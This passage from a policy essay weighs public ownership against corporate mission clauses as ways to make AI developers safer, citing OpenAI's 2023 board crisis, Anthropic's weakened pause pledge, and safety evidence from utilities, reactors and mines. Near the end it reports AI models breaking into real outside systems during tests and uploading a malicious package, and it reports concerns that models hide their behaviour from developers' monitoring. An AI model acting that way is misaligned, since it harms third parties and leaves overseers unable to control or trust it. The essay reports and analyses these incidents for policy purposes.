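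Supporters hope for a comparison like the one President Roosevelt described in the 1930s, when he called publicly owned American power stations a yardstick. Citizens could compare the prices of a public body such as the Tennessee Valley Authority with those of private utilities to see whether they were being overcharged. The utilities complained that the comparison was unfair because the authority had cheap government money, and an AI developer could make the same complaint about a subsidised model.

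A public model could put competitive pressure on private companies over anything users notice and care about. If private chatbots filled their answers with advertising or companies sold people's conversations, users could move to a public one that did neither. A public laboratory could also publish its specification and let researchers study its weights, which would make it harder for private companies to justify secrecy. If companies claimed that three months of testing was impossible, a regulator could check the claim against a public laboratory that did it. The regulator would have to be separate from the ministry that ran the laboratory, or it would be tempted to favour the government's model.

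Competition from a public model would do much less about harm to outsiders. In the example of the month's tests, most of the outsiders harmed would not be the company's customers. A business that switched to a safer public model would give up some performance and get almost none of the benefit. A criminal would choose whichever model refused least. The public model would give careful customers a safer option, but it wouldn't take other companies' models off the market.

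Cost also limits what a public model could do. Anthropic's commitments for one year come to more than a third of the research portfolio that Congress oversees. A government that spent less might still build a good model for schools, courts and hospitals, where privacy and reliability matter more than being first, but that model would put little pressure on frontier companies. If the government spent enough to compete with them, it would give them another rival to stay ahead of, and its ministers would push for their own model to be the best.

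## Have mission clauses held when they cost money?

In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said she expects the real test of Anthropic's mission to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. OpenAI was the first AI company to face such a conflict.

### Five days at OpenAI

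It is hard to write a stronger mission clause than the one OpenAI had in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and owed investors nothing. The company told investors in writing that they would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion for 49 per cent of the profit-making company, but had no say over who sat on the board.

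On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, telling Microsoft only a few minutes beforehand. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that a senior manager then objected that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, and that a director replied that destroying the company might be consistent with the mission.

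Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, so its opponents pressed it to reverse its decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Other investors, led by the venture fund Thrive Capital, campaigned for his return. By 20 November, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first named to replace him. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because Thrive was arranging to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

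The clause remained legally valid but failed in practice. It gave the directors control of the company's shares, contracts and computers, but most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could quit, and a rich partner was ready to hire them. A government that took over an AI company against its staff's wishes would have the same problem.

It is less clear that the directors were defending safety. They publicly accused Altman of not being candid with them, and journalists reported that some of them also feared he was selling products too fast. But a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is strong evidence that directors can't easily remove a popular chief executive whose staff hold valuable shares, but weaker evidence about what would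 happen if a board held back a single dangerous model and left the chief executive in place.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2025

From 2019 OpenAI had also capped each investor's return at a fixed multiple of the money invested, up to 100 times for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap. Fried and Reiter attribute the change at least partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had made new funding conditional on it.

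The cap on investors' returns would have mattered most if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. Suppose investors had put in $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that, and the company eventually paid out $500 billion. The investors would have received $100 billion and the nonprofit $400 billion. With the 26 per cent stake it held in October 2025 and no cap, the nonprofit would receive $130 billion. If the company paid out only $80 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but would get about $21 billion from its stake. The nonprofit would therefore get more from ordinary success than it would have under the cap, but it has lost most of its claim on the extreme wealth that advanced AI might create.

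In the same negotiations, an investor's demand was enough to end OpenAI's limit on profit, but the nonprofit kept control of the company because the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. This supports the case for public oversight, though not for public ownership.

OpenAI has shortened its mission statement. In 2015 the nonprofit promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fried and Reiter find that OpenAI had dropped this phrase by 2019, when its mission was to build artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits everyone. The current mission is only to ensure that such intelligence benefits all of humanity. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the loss of the word "safely" was unimportant, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to look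 after safety and the Foundation can still veto releases.

He may be too relaxed about this. The word "safely" does appear in the company's charter, but in a sentence about what OpenAI may do, such as supporting efforts to develop the technology safely. Under the charter's strictest rule, directors must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. If the mission is only to benefit humanity, a director who believes that faster AI will cure diseases could vote in good faith for an early release. The old wording would have made that vote harder to defend. Nobody has yet tested the new rules against public shareholders, since OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

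### A lawsuit that ended on a deadline

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, claiming they had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth $800 billion. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

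After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI argued that the three years the law allowed him had run out long before he sued, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that he could not have recognised the breach until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

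A time limit on lawsuits makes a mission much harder to enforce. Companies usually drift from their missions in steps, so a donor who sues after the first step may look paranoid, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. Few donors could pay for such a case. The donor who sued OpenAI could, but he was running a competitor, and after the verdict OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival.

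Musk's own AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the legal form that OpenAI and Anthropic use. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The records don't include xAI's reason for the change, so money may not have been the motive. But the case shows that the legal form alone gives a mission little protection. xAI had no mission guardian who could object, and because it didn't announce the change, the public didn't find out for more than a year.

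### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's clearest retreat was from a promise that was never in its charter. In 2023 it published a policy of holding back a model if its safety measures were not good enough for what the model could do. It weakened this commitment in February 2026. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic used to pause development of a model it could classify as dangerous. Under the new policy, it would end the pause if a competitor released a comparable or better model.

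The change is reasonable in that, if a rival already sells something equally dangerous, a pause by Anthropic prevents little harm and sends customers to a developer that may be less careful. But a pause would have been expensive mainly because competitors would use it to overtake Anthropic, so the new condition removes the promise in most of the situations where keeping it would be expensive. The leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival will usually have a comparable model or be about to release one.

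The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have vetoed the new policy, because it has power only over directors. The directors it has appointed are not all outsiders. Fried and Reiter list four appointed by April 2026, including Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president.

Anthropic has also kept to its mission when doing so lost it business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, after which President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its models. The refusal lost Anthropic a large customer and caused it a great deal of trouble, but a long pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers. So far it has stood up to a customer but made an exception for competitors, as one would expect from a company that thinks it can do good only by staying at the frontier.

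### What the prospectus told investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to list its risks, which took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models might improve too fast for it to adopt adequate safety measures. Nolan adds that its models now do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a badly behaved model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also expects that it may get worse at measuring its models' alignment because they are getting better at hiding what they are doing.

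These warnings are not strong evidence of good faith, because a company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus invites lawsuits from shareholders. They do make it harder for shareholders to complain later that Anthropic's caution surprised them, particularly as Anthropic had also warned that its governance might lead to decisions against their financial interests. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing both the danger and how much it would give up to avoid it, to sound like a normal business.

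Anthropic has told its investors that it might cause a catastrophe too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover. This warning supports the case for public control.

Investors were not put off. Two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares closed the first day at $97.17 and fell to $88.91 the next day. Investors who expected the trustees to give up a large part of the profit would presumably have offered less. The share price is consistent with two explanations: the buyers may believe that safety is good for sales, or that the company will set its mission aside whenever it becomes expensive.

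Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Ortutay a reason for the second belief. Trustees who disagree with the company would have to make the effort to remove directors, and they may be unable to remove a majority, because one of the trust's four seats also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. But Gadinis thinks the listing could also help the mission, because many more people will now question the company about safety, and it will want to answer because it needs investors' trust.

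### The argument from Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that mission guardians will be too timid, but they also worry that guardians whom investors can't dismiss may do too much. Such guardians answer to nobody, and nobody can reward them for serving the mission well, because benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit. They may cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and also defeating their own mission. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, Fried and Reiter know of only one company, an ice cream maker, that has given such people power over investors with sharply different interests.

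When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a separate board. Nine of the board's eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that supported the local economy.

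In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because it did not want its ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Its parent company, Unilever, had objected. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the licensee could hardly have stopped selling in the territories alone. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, politicians condemned the company, and several lawsuits followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving it permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories.

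Ben & Jerry's lost its independent board after Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in December 2025. The new parent imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned when the parent told them to sign its code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors put the investors' whole stake at risk to remove a chief executive they didn't trust. He stayed, and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports describe as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 structure leaves this risk in place. They consider Anthropic's structure safer for investors because, when they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority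 of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

### Were the guardians too strong or too weak?

The argument depends on three companies, and the evidence from each is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion soon after the 2021 announcement, but the company published disappointing results the same week. They add that its chief executive later resigned, but one of their sources, a Reuters report, links his departure to a failed takeover bid. Gioino puts the fall in value at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, which leaves even more time for other causes. Fried discloses that he once gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers, which doesn't make the analysis wrong but means he wasn't a complete outsider to the subject.

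The bigger difficulty is that the same facts support an opposite conclusion. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever controlled the company's staff, its website and the sale of its business in Israel. OpenAI's directors failed because they could not keep the staff. In both cases the guardians had too little power to win the fight they started. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, reads the Ben & Jerry's case this way and blames a parent company that nobody could restrain. On this reading, a company serious about its mission should give its guardians more power or restrict the owner, and a kill switch would make things worse.

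Fried and Reiter admit that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they doubt that investors would use one when humanity was really in danger, because the investors would fear public anger or government intervention. That is plausible for a danger that might kill the investors too, but less convincing for smaller disasters. In the earlier example of a month's testing, investors could agree with the guardians about every figure and still be $50 million better off without the tests. Guardians who know this will probably not insist on the tests, so investors may never need to use the switch.

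Anthropic's flotation appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to the founders and employees. This should make the trustees less afraid of investors and more careful not to upset the people they supervise. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement had not been tested, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Neither Sutskever nor Murati appointed similar trustees at their new companies.

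Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, other companies will take up whatever profitable work the guardians refuse. This matters more to the public than to investors, because a guardian that stops its own company from building something dangerous can't stop another company from building it.

### Foundations and other benefit corporations

Many older companies belong to foundations or trusts, so a larger sample is possible. A foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, and a charitable trust controls about 80 per cent of the votes in The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trust exists to pay for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation mostly pays for research and good causes, so both need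 their companies to make money. But OpenAI's Foundation may have to ask its company to make less money.

Studies of these companies do show that a business can do well without owners who seek profit for themselves. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as the others. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) studied just over a hundred such companies in Denmark and found that those whose foundations kept more distance from the managers, for example by not sharing directors with the company, tended to earn more. This is only a correlation, but it is not encouraging for OpenAI, where all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board in 2025.

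Neither study measured whether the companies gave up profit to protect outsiders. Novo Nordisk's insulin pricing suggests that foundation ownership doesn't guarantee that a company will do so. Its foundation lists humanitarian purposes among its aims, which might have been expected to protect patients who depended on the drug. Yet investigators for the US Senate's finance committee found in 2021 that the company had repeatedly raised its American insulin prices in step with a competitor's.

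Hershey is the best-measured case of a mission costing investors money. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell the company so that the school's wealth would not depend on a single business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because the town of Hershey could lose jobs, and the trustees gave up. Klick and Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, the announcement raised Hershey's share price by more than 25 per cent and the cancellation lowered it by about 12 per cent. They calculated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

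The attorney general had forced the company to put jobs ahead of profit, in a town whose residents could vote. But the trust's mission was to educate poor children, and Klick and Sitkoff think the sale would have served them better. California's attorney general has similar powers over OpenAI, and might also be tempted to enforce the mission that voters would prefer rather than the one in the charter.

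Benefit corporations provide even less evidence. Ortutay names three publicly traded ones: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies. All are far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva was already listed when it became a benefit corporation in 2021, with about 99 per cent of votes cast in favour. Shareholders had little reason to object, because Veeva's stated public benefit is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would probably do anyway.

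A company's legal form can matter when someone offers to buy it. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors agreed in 2022 to sell it to Elon Musk. Even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum, the law would have given them little room to refuse, because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price, though they would also have been free to accept the offer.

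Other evidence suggests that companies often neglect such commitments when nobody enforces them. In 2015, the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray looked for the public reports that state laws required from early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten companies in the sample had produced one. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public that year with a certificate for good social conduct, which it could keep only by becoming a benefit corporation. After activist investors bought shares in 2017, the board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy let the certificate lapse.

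### Do mission-bound companies behave more safely?

If missions work, companies with them should take more care than companies without them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control.

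The two companies with mission guardians scored only slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation and scored much closer to them than to Meta. The index also relies largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so companies that explain themselves well get better scores.

Accidents are harder to present favourably than policies, and they don't show that mission-bound companies are safer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued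 their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

A count of these incidents can't rank the companies. A developer that tests its models more often will have more accidents during tests, and one that looks harder for accidents will find more. Anthropic's detailed disclosure may be a sign of care. But the company's mission did not prevent a basic mistake in setting up a dangerous test, and ordinary companies made similar mistakes.

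The most thorough outside check on a mission-bound company came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend, was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

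This counts against the idea that a mission makes a company safe. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the risk will rise as the models improve, regardless of the charter. On the other hand, METR could reach this conclusion only because it had seen non-public material. An ordinary company might have refused to share that material, though a law could require every company to give the same access.

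Even a clear difference in safety between the companies would not prove that mission clauses caused it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to take more care, then chose a legal form that suited that aim and attracted staff who shared their concerns. The same people might have run an ordinary corporation in much the same way. Google DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI long before they sold their company to Google, which may explain why it scores so much better than Meta despite having a similar kind of owner.

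Comparing one company with itself at different times reduces this problem, because many of the same people are in charge. Anthropic published its promise to hold back dangerous models in September 2023, when the trust could elect only one director in five. It weakened the promise in February 2026, when the trust had the right to elect a majority. On this evidence, the trust's growing power did not make the company stricter. But competition had also become much fiercer by then, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have weakened the promise further without the trust.

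## Does removing the profit motive make organisations safer?

A public owner could take more care than a private one because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example of liability, a company worth $1.5 trillion would save at most $1.5 billion by removing a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, while society would save $10 billion. Suppose that removing this risk took a delay costing $2 billion. Society would be $8 billion better off with the delay, but the company would be at least $500 million worse off, so it would release the model without the delay.

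A public owner would decide differently if its officials cared enough about the harm to the public. Officials who counted the full $2 billion cost of the delay but only 10 per cent of the harm would value the benefit of waiting at $1 billion, and would release the model too. They would delay it if they gave the harm at least 20 per cent of its full weight. This threshold is low, which is the best reason to expect public ownership to help. The threshold rises if officials exaggerate the cost of waiting. A minister who has promised to release the model before an election might treat the delay as costing $6 billion, and would then delay only if they gave the harm at least 60 per cent of its full weight.

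A perfectly public-spirited owner would make a different decision from the company only if a delay cost between $1.5 billion and $10 billion, when the owner would wait and the company would not. A delay that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile for both the company and society, and one that cost $12 billion would be worthwhile for neither.

### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) sets out economists' standard model of how owners treat quality, developed to ask whether governments should run prisons or pay companies to do it. Ownership matters in the model because no contract covers everything a government wants from a prison. If one did, the government could hold an employee or a contractor to the same terms. The owner has the right to make any changes the contract doesn't mention, so a company that owns a prison might hire cheaper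 guards without breaking its contract, and the prison would become more dangerous.

In the model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which harms quality, or on improving quality. A private manager can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, while the government suffers the loss of quality. He has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and he gets half of its value. A public manager needs permission for either kind of change, so he has to take the harm to quality into account. But he gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government can replace him and still use his ideas.

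The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that the government could use half of a public manager's ideas without him, which leaves him a quarter of the gain.

| Change | Manager's effort | Gain to society, before effort | Private manager's gain | Public manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employ fewer testers, saving $10m but doing $9m of damage | $2m | $1m | $10m | $0.25m |
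| Invent a safety method worth $10m | $4m | $10m | $5m | $2.5m |

Only the new method would benefit society. The private manager makes both changes, and the public manager makes neither. Private ownership is better here because society gains $6 million from the method, after paying for the effort, and loses only $1 million on the cut. If there were ten such cuts for every new method, society would lose $10 million on them and do better with the public manager.

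Hart and colleagues conclude that private owners always have lower costs but may provide higher or lower quality. Public ownership is clearly better if the damage from cost-cutting almost equals the savings, and either new ideas matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason as private owners to look for them.

AI safety meets the model's central condition, because nobody can yet write a contract or licence that fully specifies a safe AI model. Cutting costs could also do enormous damage. In the example of the $2 billion delay, the expected harm from releasing early far exceeds the savings. The three economists leave cases this extreme out of their model.

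The condition about new ideas isn't met, because safety research is young and a better method might protect people more than any amount of care with the present ones. This favours private ownership, but less than the model implies, because in the model the government buys the service and so pays for improvements. An AI company's customers pay for improvements they notice, and hardly anyone pays it to make a disaster less likely for strangers. A government could change that by paying for new safety methods, whoever owned the laboratory.

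The model also assumes that the government can observe the quality of the service, even if it couldn't prove that quality in court. Officials who can't tell whether an AI model is safe may approve a harmful cut, so public ownership would lose part of its advantage. If regulators developed better tests, they could write more of their requirements into a licence, and ownership would matter less.

The basic model assumes that politicians serve the public. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because buyers will pay bribes for profitable contracts, while politicians who reward supporters with jobs privatise too little. They add that the extra staff may make a public service better than it needs to be. In a laboratory testing dangerous models, having too many testers would do little harm.

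### Staff who believe in the work

Managers in this model work for money, but many people in hospitals, armies and AI companies also care about what their organisation does. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* studies organisations whose staff believe in a mission. When employers and employees want the same thing, people work hard without large bonuses, so weaker financial rewards might not harm a public laboratory much. But such an organisation can become conservative and resist new ideas. Its staff could help by resisting a minister who wanted a hasty release, but they could also be slow to replace a familiar safety method that had stopped working.

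*Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* (Besley and Ghatak, 2003) explains that both public bodies and private nonprofits can match workers to missions they prefer. Nationalisation could break some of these matches and create others. A researcher who joined Anthropic to make AI safe might not want to work for the Department of War, though someone who refuses to enrich shareholders might gladly take the job.

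The mission also has to be clear. People whose pay depends on one measurable goal tend to neglect goals that are harder to measure, which is a good argument against rewarding AI managers for sales. But a public agency usually has several goals and no agreed way to rank them. Its managers can justify almost any decision by citing one of them, and may follow whichever goal their minister checks most often. Senator Sanders's bill lists five goals without ranking them, so a director could defend an early release as good for solvency or a late one as good for public safety.

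### Public and private utilities under the same law

Governments own many power plants, hospitals and water utilities that do the same work as private ones under the same laws. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares the two groups using American records. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants (11 per cent government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 per cent) from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities (89 per cent government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. The comparisons adjust for size, local incomes, state, year and earlier violations.

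| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water violations that threaten health | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
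| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are smaller than they look. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. The result on testing and reporting is the most relevant to AI. A waterworks may break a health limit because its river is dirty, but its managers are usually responsible if it fails to take samples or publish results.

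Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to the incentives of managers and regulators. A private utility can usually pass compliance costs on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges. A regulator that fines a public waterworks takes money from the residents it is trying to protect, and it can't credibly threaten to close the town's only water supply. Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

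Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study of drinking water that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that there are several differences by ownership in that study's figures, and that the figures broadly match their own after allowing for the different methods. Their result on air pollution is less secure, because when they included every type of large facility, public ones still did slightly worse but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

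Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. Only 15 of the power plants were federal, so the study provides little evidence about a federal laboratory with a large budget. Such a laboratory might find it easier to pay for compliance, but its regulator could have even more trouble punishing it, because both would answer to the same president. In a shorter account in *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggest several remedies, including subsidies for compliance, changes to regulators' incentives and privatisation. For AI, letting the regulator block a release would probably work better than fines, because managers can ignore a fine that taxpayers pay but would still need permission to release their model.

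### Nuclear reactors with more to gain from running

Nuclear power resembles AI in that a rare accident could do far more damage than the operator could pay for. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. This strengthened the profit motive, and some policymakers expected safety to suffer.

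*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years. Safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sold reactors also produced about a tenth more electricity.

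These results are uncertain because reactor accidents are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the stronger profit motive did not make the reactors measurably less safe.

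Most of the sellers were also private. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. The episode is therefore evidence about the effects of a stronger or weaker profit motive, not of state ownership.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) compares the reliability of nuclear reactors, including state-owned ones, across 38 countries. It finds that market reforms brought large improvements in the United States and Canada, and modest ones or none elsewhere. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available to run 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those of France's state-controlled operator. French reactors had done better in earlier decades, and researchers attributed this partly to a single national company that ran similar reactors and could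 pass lessons between sites. A national AI laboratory might share lessons just as easily. But reliability is a poor guide to safety, because a reactor may be shut down through either bad management or caution.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains why the profit motive might make nuclear plants safer. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money during a long shutdown and has good reason to prevent the faults that cause one. She stresses that this depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. The profit motive also doesn't give owners enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits what they would have to pay.

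A private AI company under a strong licensing law would be in a similar position, since withdrawing a model could cost it billions. Hausman also warns that owners of plants about to close may skip repairs because they have no future profits to protect. By the same reasoning, an AI company close to bankruptcy might cut its testing first. Schneier and Sanders's plan to wait for a crash could therefore leave AI companies privately owned during their most dangerous months.

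### Coal mines in America, China and Wales

American coal mines provide stronger evidence that the type of private owner matters. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 mines with 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed on a stock market at some time. ("Public" in the title means listed, not state-owned.) They compared the same mines under listed and unlisted owners, using safety violations from 1993 to 2018 and deaths from 1985 to 2018.

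After a mine came to be owned by a listed company, it produced about 13 per cent more coal per hour worked. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57 per cent, while those they thought likely to cause one did not increase. Each mine also had about one more death every ten years, an increase more than four times as large as the average death rate in the whole sample.

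The increases came entirely in years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders who don't run a mine can't easily tell whether a bad year is due to low prices or bad management, so Gilje and Wittry think managers of listed companies feel pressure to raise output and take risks that will probably go unnoticed. Owners of unlisted companies know their mines better, and often live near them. When inspectors' offices moved further away, only the listed companies' mines became less safe.

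This is troubling for Anthropic after its flotation in November 2026, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' special share limit shareholders' power over its managers. The estimates rest on only 68 listed companies and a few waves of takeovers and flotations. They also don't imply that a state would be a safer owner. Voters know even less than shareholders about why a project is late, so a public manager could also be tempted to take risks that probably won't show.

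*Analysis of embedded non-safety regulation games* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares China's state-owned mines with its township and village mines, which belonged to local collectives or private owners. It describes a far worse fatality record in the township and village mines between 1980 and 2014. But these mines were also smaller, less mechanised and less closely regulated, so the profit motive can't explain the whole difference.

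Their owners also could not be sure of keeping them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* reports that the government closed many small mines in 1998 because there was too much coal, and argues that private owners without lasting rights were unwilling to pay for safety. The threat of nationalisation could have the same effect on AI companies. A company that expected to lose its laboratory next year would have less reason to start safety research that might take five years to produce results.

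State-owned mines also had deadly accidents, including an explosion at the Tunlan mine that killed 78 miners in February 2009. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shanxi Coal Mine Blast and the Failure of Safety Governance* reports that many state mines had exceeded their safety margins as output grew. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, argued after another disaster that managers of state mines were as fixated on profit as those of private mines. It wanted miners to have a role in managing safety, whoever owned the mine.

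Official deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 3,210 in 2008. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) concludes that the official figures almost certainly reflect real progress. He attributes this partly to economic development and a changing labour market, but says state policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement. Between 2002 and 2009 the death rate fell by 70 per cent in large state mines and by almost 85 per cent in township mines. The Chinese state could therefore make mines much safer without owning them, at least when it closed or inspected the worst ones.

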